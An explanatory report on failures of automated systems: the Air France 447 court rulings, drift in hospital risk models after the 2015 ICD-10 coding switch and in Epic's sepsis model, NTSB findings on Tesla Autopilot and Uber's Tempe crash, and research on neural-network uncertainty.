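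This explanation comes from reconstructing one accident and comparing it with incidents that differed in weather, crew and aircraft settings. Such evidence cannot show how much startle, unfamiliar controls and the cockpit displays each contributed to the outcome. The evidence is strongest for the crew's first reaction, since the TAM pilots also pulled back when their autopilot disconnected. It is weaker for the rest of the flight, because the TAM pilots recovered, unlike the Air France crew.

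The BEA issued 41 recommendations, including some on pilot training, simulators, cockpit design and the replacement of a resting captain. Work on stall training was already under way after the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop in February 2009, which had led American investigators to call for simulators that could reproduce full stalls. An international working group led by the Royal Aeronautical Society advised that training should continue throughout a pilot's career, deliberately provoke surprise, and include some practice in real aircraft capable of aerobatics.

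The crash led to changes in the rules for airspeed sensors and in pilot training, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* notes that it did not lead to major technical changes. Better sensors are less likely to fail, and better training improves a crew's chances when they do, but the crew must still make sense of the failure within seconds.

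### The dispute over blame

The BEA's summary describes the accident as a succession of six events. The first is the disagreement between the measured speeds, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do, from the abrupt control inputs to the failure to recognise the stall. BEA investigations aim to improve safety, not to assign blame, and much of the report's analysis concerns weaknesses in training, displays and the handling of earlier incidents. Read alone, the list can therefore give the misleading impression that the report is a verdict of pilot error.

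French courts reached opposite conclusions on whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved these mistakes caused the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but then appealed the acquittal.

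After an eight-week trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France on 21 May 2026. It declared them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. She called the crash a disaster waiting to happen and said the companies could have avoided it if they had grasped how serious the failure was.

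According to the Associated Press, Air France was accused of not training its pilots for iced probes despite the risk, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines urgently or to make sure that crews were trained. An investigation by the agency had found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

Air France and Airbus have consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. Some evidence in the BEA's report supports them. The probes met requirements stricter than the certification standards, and the European regulator had examined the icing incidents and decided not to make replacement compulsory. Other crews also got through the same fault safely. But many of those crews had omitted the procedure or distrusted the stall warning, which makes it hard to sustain a defence that depends on pilots responding correctly.

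The judge's causal argument is compatible with the BEA's findings, because a pilot can make an error that the people who trained him and designed his cockpit could have foreseen. The word "solely" is harder to reconcile with those findings, because the copilot's prolonged climb turned a recoverable fault into a stall, and the investigators never fully explained why he climbed. The main French pilots' union took a narrower position than the court, saying that it would be unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible.

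Air France said it regretted the conviction and pointed out that the courts had previously cleared it. Airbus said it wanted the legal issues re-examined. Both companies announced in May 2026 that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, told Reuters that a third full trial was possible if that court found fault with the verdict.

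## Clinical prediction models after changes in patients and coding, 2015 to 2026

A hospital's risk model usually has only one source for each fact about a patient, whereas Flight 447's computers could compare three airspeed readings. If that source changes its format, the model can keep producing plausible numbers for years. In October 2015 the United States replaced the codes that hospitals used to record diagnoses, which changed the input to many such models at once.

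### From a patient's record to a probability

Many clinical models use logistic regression, which works like a weighted checklist. Software turns each item in the record into a number x, such as 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for a patient without it. It multiplies each x by a coefficient b, which the developers estimated from past patients, and adds the results to a constant:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

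The total z is the logarithm of the odds, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability.

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. One input is a heart-failure flag with a coefficient of 0.8. The flag is 1 if the patient's record contains any heart-failure code from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. In October 2015, staff switch to ICD-10, and the code for unspecified heart failure changes from 428.0 to I50.9, but nobody updates the flag to include the new codes.

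| | Old codes | New codes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure flag | 1 | 0 |
| Flag's contribution to z | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total z | −1.386 | −2.186 |
| Predicted risk | 20% | 10.1% |

The patient is just as ill as before, but her predicted risk has halved. If nurses call everyone with a risk above 15%, they will no longer call her.

These failures don't produce an error message. The software checks whether the record contains a code on the list, and most patients' records don't, so finding none is a valid result. A wrong risk estimate of 10% is also plausible, so a check for impossible values would not catch it. Laboratory results and vital signs can fail in the same way. Patients have only the tests their doctors order, so developers build models to tolerate gaps, often by carrying the last reading forward. If a software upgrade renames a field, such a model treats the missing data as a test that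 nobody ordered.

Someone could spot the fault by counting the flags across all patients, because new heart-failure cases would drop to zero overnight. The fault would be less obvious in a model that looks back several years, because existing patients would lose their old codes gradually.

### What happened when hospitals changed their records

Researchers usually use the area under the curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic, to measure how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

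One of the largest measured drops in model performance came after Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive care record system in 2008. Heart rate had been item 211 in the old system and became item 220045 in the new one, and the other measurements also got new names. Most researchers using the hospital's public dataset could not study the effect, because the dataset shifts each patient's dates to a random point between 2100 and 2200 to protect privacy.

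Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real years for 21,877 intensive care stays. They trained models to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether the patient would die in intensive care. Even when they retrained the models every year on all earlier data, the AUC of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Most of the models did not recover quickly as records in the new format entered the training data.

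The team then grouped the 181 measurements by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate items counted as heart rate. The random forest's largest drop shrank to 0.06. The grouping was specific to this database, so another hospital would need experts to make its own. An automatic method of compressing the data did worse than using the raw fields.

The usual way of testing, which shuffles patients from all years together, would have hidden much of the problem. Nestor and colleagues found that the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on the raw fields when they tested it this way, but averaged 0.76, with large swings from year to year, when they tested it in date order.

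Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, used later records from the same hospital to study the 2015 coding switch. Their models predicted sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. They took the list of inputs from a commercial sepsis model by Epic Systems, a maker of health record software, but did not have the model itself. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients without retraining. They then repeated the experiment without the nine inputs that relied on diagnosis codes.

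| AUC by years of care | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, without codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

By the last period, the neural network with codes was little better than guessing. Removing the codes prevented most of that decline. The codes had added very little in tests that mixed all the years, where the network scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them.

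The logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so the coding switch cannot explain its decline. Yang and colleagues found another likely cause in how they identified sepsis, which required an antibiotic order and a laboratory sample at about the same time. Staff were taking fewer samples early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's recent acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its patients and therefore its practices.

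A second set of models used only age and six vital signs, the inputs of a rival product from the company Dascena. The neural network version's score fell only from 0.723 to 0.707. A change of coding system has little effect on what a blood pressure reading means.

Translating the old codes into new ones helps but may not be enough. The ICD-10 list of diagnosis codes is about five times as long as the ICD-9 list. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) report that 27% of diagnosis codes have complicated translations and 3% have none. They studied insurance claims from people with coronary artery disease and converted every old code with the official tables. A model trained on data up to the end of 2013 still got gradually worse at predicting heart failure and stroke, and then much worse between October and December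 2015. Some diagnoses became about twice as common in the records as soon as the codes changed.

### Suicide-risk models that survived the switch

Other models performed about as well after the same change as before it. Seven American health systems had pooled records from 2009 to 2015 to predict suicide attempts and deaths in the 90 days after a visit. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* tested the models for suicide attempts on about 6.4 million visits after the change. The AUC was 0.862 for visits to mental health specialists, compared with 0.851 in the original data, and 0.864 for general medical visits, compared with 0.853.

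The results were mixed. Among the specialist visits with the highest scores, the model predicted a suicide attempt after 17.4%, but one followed only 12.0%. For deaths by suicide after specialist visits, the AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.806, although the test included only 356 deaths.

Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) tracked a similar model's performance for longer, across 13.1 million visits from late 2015 to 2019 in four large health systems. Its AUC stayed between 0.840 and 0.849. New models that the researchers built for each year did no better than the old one.

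The original models may have continued to perform well for two reasons. Each health system kept its research data in a shared standard format, and similar preparation helped in the Boston experiment. The models also used up to five years of history, so a patient seen in 2016 still had diagnoses from before the switch. But neither study was designed to test these explanations. The first evaluation also used research databases rather than a hospital's live software, which could still have unmapped codes.

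The switch could also distort the outcome a model was supposed to predict. Under ICD-9, staff recorded that an overdose was deliberate with a separate, optional code for its cause. ICD-10 includes the intent in the main code and requires it. *Changes in Coding of Suicide Attempts or Self-Harm*, which tracked diagnoses at a network of health systems from April 2014 to March 2016, found an abrupt rise in recorded self-inflicted injuries at the changeover. It concluded that the rise almost certainly came from the new codes and not from any change in behaviour. An analyst who checked an old model against the new records might conclude that it had started to underestimate risk, even if its predictions were as good as before.

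### Stable rankings and drifting probabilities

In calibration drift, a model's predicted probabilities become steadily less accurate, though it can still rank patients well. If every patient's score z is too high by the same amount, all the predicted risks will be too high, but the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, will not change.

Davis and colleagues found this pattern in 2017 in models of kidney injury acquired in hospital. They used admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 to build seven models by different methods, including logistic regression and neural networks, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AUC stayed at around 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk. The injury's frequency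 had fallen from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, which is a form of the label shift in the earlier flu example. A model that kept predicting an average of 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter. Patients had also become older and were taking more medicines.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

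| | Start of study (2001) | End of study (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |

By the end, the model predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred. Actual mortality had fallen, while the model's predictions had risen because surgeons were operating on patients with more of its risk factors.

The harm from drift depends on how a hospital uses the scores. If every score were too high by the same amount, a clinic that offers extra help to the 5% of patients with the highest scores would still choose the same people, but a clinic that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would treat too many. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration drifted in models for sepsis and delirium, but calculated that the drift made no difference to their clinical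 usefulness.

Checks on the AUC therefore miss some failures. Unmapped codes disrupt the model's ranking of patients by risk, so the AUC can reveal them if enough patients are affected. A steady change in how common an outcome is does not affect the ranking, so analysts can detect it only by comparing the predicted number of cases with the actual number. Both checks require the true outcomes, which arrive later than the predictions.

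### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its own sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

Such an alert concerns the patient's condition, not doubt about the model, so it is not a self-triggered escalation. If the model misses a case of sepsis, it gives a low score and staff receive no alert, as with a healthy patient.

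*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic and the surge in sepsis alerts that came with it in 2020. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called substantially worse than the developer had reported.

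At the threshold tested, the model identified 33% of the hospitalisations with sepsis. Only 12% of those it flagged involved sepsis, so staff who investigated every flagged patient would have checked about eight for each one with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

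External tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one American network in 2023. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites that comparison as evidence that such models' performance depends on how complex a hospital's patients are and how common sepsis is among them.

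### Different patients or the wrong target

Epic's model may have had a low AUC at Michigan because the patients there differed from those Epic used to develop it, which would be a distribution shift. Or the model may have learned to predict something other than sepsis as doctors understand it. In that case it would have failed even on the patients it was trained on, although Epic's own tests would not have shown this if they used the same definition of sepsis as the training data.

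Wong, Currey and colleagues list possible reasons for the first version's poor results, including poor transfer between hospitals and outcome labels that did not reflect clinical sepsis. They also mention that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they learn little from a score that rises after the prescription.

A hospital can retrain or recalibrate the model on recent cases if its patients have changed, but retraining on more cases with the same wrong label will reproduce the mistake.

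An experiment with the second version of Epic's sepsis model shows how much the definition of sepsis matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024 without showing staff the scores. They then compared the same scores, from 198,494 visits, with each of three standard definitions of sepsis, including Sepsis-3, the one used to train the model.

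| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The AUC varied by 0.09 across definitions, with the same patients and model. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version at four health systems using a single definition, and the AUC varied by 0.10, from 0.82 to 0.92. The choice of definition can therefore affect the AUC about as much as the choice of health system, though the comparison is rough because each system had adapted the model to its own records.

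Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was just following the doctors' suspicions. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactic acid test, another common response to suspected sepsis. Whether the model seems to follow the doctors' suspicions therefore depends partly on which of their actions counts as the first sign of suspicion.

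### The second version and its missing blood counts

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a logistic regression, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits and ran the first version in the background for comparison. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the second version performed better at every one. All four had adjusted the second version to local data, so the study could not separate the effect of that adjustment from the effect of the new design.

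The second version still produces many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of the patients who developed sepsis, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed it. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

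Epic found that the new version's scores in a patient's first hour were unreliable if there was no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine test. It recommended disregarding those scores, and the researchers did so. In the invented heart-failure example, by contrast, the software treated a missing code as a sign of lower risk.

At Michigan, 30.1% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour and before any blood count was available, so they had no usable prediction before they became ill. At Emory the figure was 9.8%. Staff had to recognise sepsis in these patients without the model. The study left them out of its accuracy figures, which therefore describe only the cases in which the model had a chance to help. How often patients become ill before a prediction is available depends partly on how quickly a hospital can take and process blood samples.

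## Driving crashes caused by misperception, 2016 to 2018

A driver whose car misreads the road has only seconds to notice. Between 2016 and 2018, three people died in US crashes in which software was steering and controlling the speed while someone in the driver's seat was supposed to keep watch. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents without assigning blame, investigated all three crashes.

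### From sensors to brakes

Driving software continually detects objects around the car using cameras, radar (radio waves) and lidar (laser light). It classifies each object, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian, and predicts where it will go. If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the software steers around the object or brakes. Each step relies on the one before, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction and a failure to brake, even when the brakes work.

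SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, based on how much of the driving the car does and who must watch the road. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers within a lane and controls the speed, but the driver must always monitor the road. From Level 3 upwards, the software does most of the monitoring. An automated driving system performs all the driving tasks, though it may do so only on certain roads.

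Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which needed a driver to supervise it. Uber's test car was designed to drive itself on routes that the company had mapped in advance, but its automated driving system was still under development, so Uber relied on an employee in the driver's seat to supervise the system and correct its mistakes.

### Williston: a truck that left no trace in the data

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

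The car's data contained no sign that its software had identified the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object, so Autopilot did not slow down. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both switched on, but neither activated. The driver had last touched the controls 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruising speed. It was a clear afternoon with the sun behind the car, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

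Investigators received data on 53 variables from Tesla and recovered images from the car's camera, but none of the images related to the crash. The public evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether the software misread the trailer or never detected it, or to test a later suggestion that a vision system able to estimate its own uncertainty might have prevented the crash.

Engineers had not designed the emergency braking to handle a truck turning across a highway, an ordinary hazard for drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, investigated possible defects and confirmed that the system had given no warning, but closed the inquiry without finding a defect. Car makers had developed such systems to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the makers NHTSA surveyed said that its system, up to the 2016 models, was designed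 to brake for crossing traffic.

Autopilot's warnings during the trip depended on whether it detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel, not on how well it was perceiving the road. It measured his attention by whether he was applying any turning force to the wheel, and the weight of his hands was enough. In 37 minutes of use, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. If he had ignored every further warning, the car would have stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing, but he could restart the warning sequence by touching the wheel.

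In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, and only while fully attentive. The road near Williston had intersections, private driveways and a speed limit of 65 mph, but the software still allowed drivers to use Autopilot there at up to 90 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning. It also made the automatic steering switch off after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

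Such crashes continued after warnings became stricter. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla drove under a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 and lost its roof in the same way. The driver died, and neither he nor Autopilot had stopped for the trailer, according to CFJC Today's *NTSB* (2019).

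### Mountain View: steering out of the lane

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that absorbs impact, on a highway in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The barrier stood where two roads split, at the end of a wedge-shaped area that traffic should not enter.

Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and towards a barrier without alerting the driver, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The car's systems did not detect the barrier, so the car sped up towards the driver's set cruising speed. No collision warning sounded, and the emergency braking did not activate. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and the driver's failure to respond. He had probably been playing a game on his phone, and he relied too much on the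 automation.

At Williston, Autopilot kept to its lane and failed to react to a hazard that someone else had created, while at Mountain View it created the hazard by steering towards the barrier. The software gave neither driver any reason to think that it had misperceived the road.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash. She was pushing her bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph.

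Unlike the Teslas, this car detected the obstacle early and left a detailed record. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between static and along the left lane |
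| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar. The software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer right around her, but 0.3 seconds later that plan would no longer work.

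Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it) and from a goal that the software assigned according to the object's label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new.

If a hypothetical person is 20 feet to the left of a car's path and one second later is 16 feet away, she is approaching at 4 feet per second and will reach the path in another four seconds. Software that has only the second position cannot tell that she is moving. Each time Uber's software relabelled Herzberg, it had only her latest position to work from, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

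When a label lasted long enough for a new tracking history to build up, the software made a different error. It assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of traveling along their lane, so it predicted that Herzberg would move up the road beside the car, although she was walking across it.

The software used the label "other" for objects it had detected but could not identify. It assigned them no goal because their general direction of travel was unknown. It therefore treated their current positions as fixed and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. The label was the closest the record came to showing uncertainty, but path prediction handled these objects as if they were known to be stationary.

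The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. That label might have worked better, although Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing the road away from crosswalks, so pedestrians there had no assigned goal. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept detecting the person and labelling them as a pedestrian.

The documented restriction was on the goals the software assigned to pedestrians. The NTSB states that the software could identify pedestrians, and it describes how the software predicted their paths away from crosswalks. Some press accounts described the limitation as more severe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's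 reports can be read that way, since it links the lack of a pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk.

Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. By the time of the crash, the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Mid-block crossings were novel only in that the system's rules for assigning goals did not cover them.

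The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It could hand control to the operator, for example when a sensor developed a fault or the car was about to leave the mapped area. It had done so 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator took the wheel three seconds after the alert. The NTSB's account does not list an object whose label kept changing among the triggers for a handover.

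### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding either of two limits on automatic braking. The first limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), although the Volvo could average 0.92 g on that road. The second limited how quickly deceleration could change to 5 metres per second cubed, so a car travelling at a steady speed would need 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted deceleration.

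In an emergency, the software withheld its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber said it introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

That concern was reasonable, because a needless emergency stop can cause a collision. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say whether false alarms played a part in any of those. The agency accepted that a short delay might make technical sense in a system under development.

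The design depended on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the NTSB's final report says the car did not alert her when it began suppressing braking for one second. IEEE Spectrum reported that it did.

Once the second had passed, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

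At Tempe the software followed the second course. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.18 seconds later. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the gradual slowdown had started by then. The car was already slowing for a right turn just ahead on its route, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

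The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misinterpreted each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But a British research centre repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

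### The operator's attention

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

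The road was much better lit than video from the car's forward-facing cameras suggests. In the video, Herzberg emerges from darkness only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash seem almost unavoidable. When police recreated the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

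That estimate assumes a level of attention that the NTSB considered hard to maintain. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they become less watchful as failures become rarer. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial operators in 1983. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of this "automation complacency". That explanation fits only partly. She put the phone in place before the drive began, so her attention did not simply fade during a dull shift.

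Uber had made it easier for such behaviour to go unnoticed. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed video of the operators, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They retrained nine and dismissed the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

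### The NTSB's verdict and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against complacency. It attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing on public roads.

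The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly influenced by drugs in her system, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The state required no application or safety review for tests with a person in the car.

Putting the operator first in this list makes sense, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But that order is somewhat at odds with the NTSB's own evidence that such inattention was predictable. Uber had built a system that was likely to make mistakes, and relied mainly on one person to protect against them.

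Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had changed several of the rules that had applied to Herzberg:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.
- It could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard even if this could only reduce the force of a collision.
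- The limit on how quickly deceleration could change rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency.

Each car again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber set up a safety department and began work on a formal safety management system, which it expected to finish in four to five years.

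Uber tested the new software in a simulation that used the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail.

Uber also said that removing the delay had not led to more braking for false alarms, which the delay was meant to prevent. But by then its cars were driving on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and false alarms may have been less common there than on the 45 mph roads of Tempe.

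## Can a neural network recognise unfamiliar input? Research from 2017 to 2026

A neural network is a program that passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Engineers adjust the settings of those calculations by training the network on examples. Researchers have long tried to make neural networks give a warning when an input is unlike their training data. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used the Williston crash to argue for this work. They wrote that if the car's software had been able to assign high uncertainty to its mistake, it "may have been able to make better decisions" and would likely have avoided disaster. In their conclusion, they claimed that real-time tools of this kind could have averted the crash.

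Both statements depend on the software having mistaken the white side of the trailer for bright sky, which the public evidence does not establish. The tools were also far too slow. Kendall and Gal's network processed an image in 150 milliseconds, but measuring its uncertainty took 50 runs, which could last about 7.5 seconds. A car at 74 mph covers almost 250 metres in that time. Kendall and Gal left a real-time method to future research.

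### Noise and lack of knowledge

Kendall and Gal distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as blur, and more training examples will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data had too few similar cases to settle the answer.

Suppose two networks, trained separately to tell cats from dogs, process a blurred photograph of a distant animal. Each assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog", so the uncertainty comes from the blur. They then process a clear photograph of a horse. One assigns 1 to "cat" and the other assigns 1 to "dog". The average is again 0.5 for each label, but all of the uncertainty now comes from the networks' disagreement.

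Researchers can separate the two kinds with entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the individual networks + disagreement

For two labels, entropy ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (evenly split). The average has an entropy of 1 bit for both the blurred photograph (1 + 0) and the horse (0 + 1), so a warning that uses only the average cannot distinguish them.

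Kendall and Gal tested the distinction by training networks to estimate distances in photographs of outdoor scenes, then trying them on indoor ones. The figures below are variances, so a larger number means more uncertainty.

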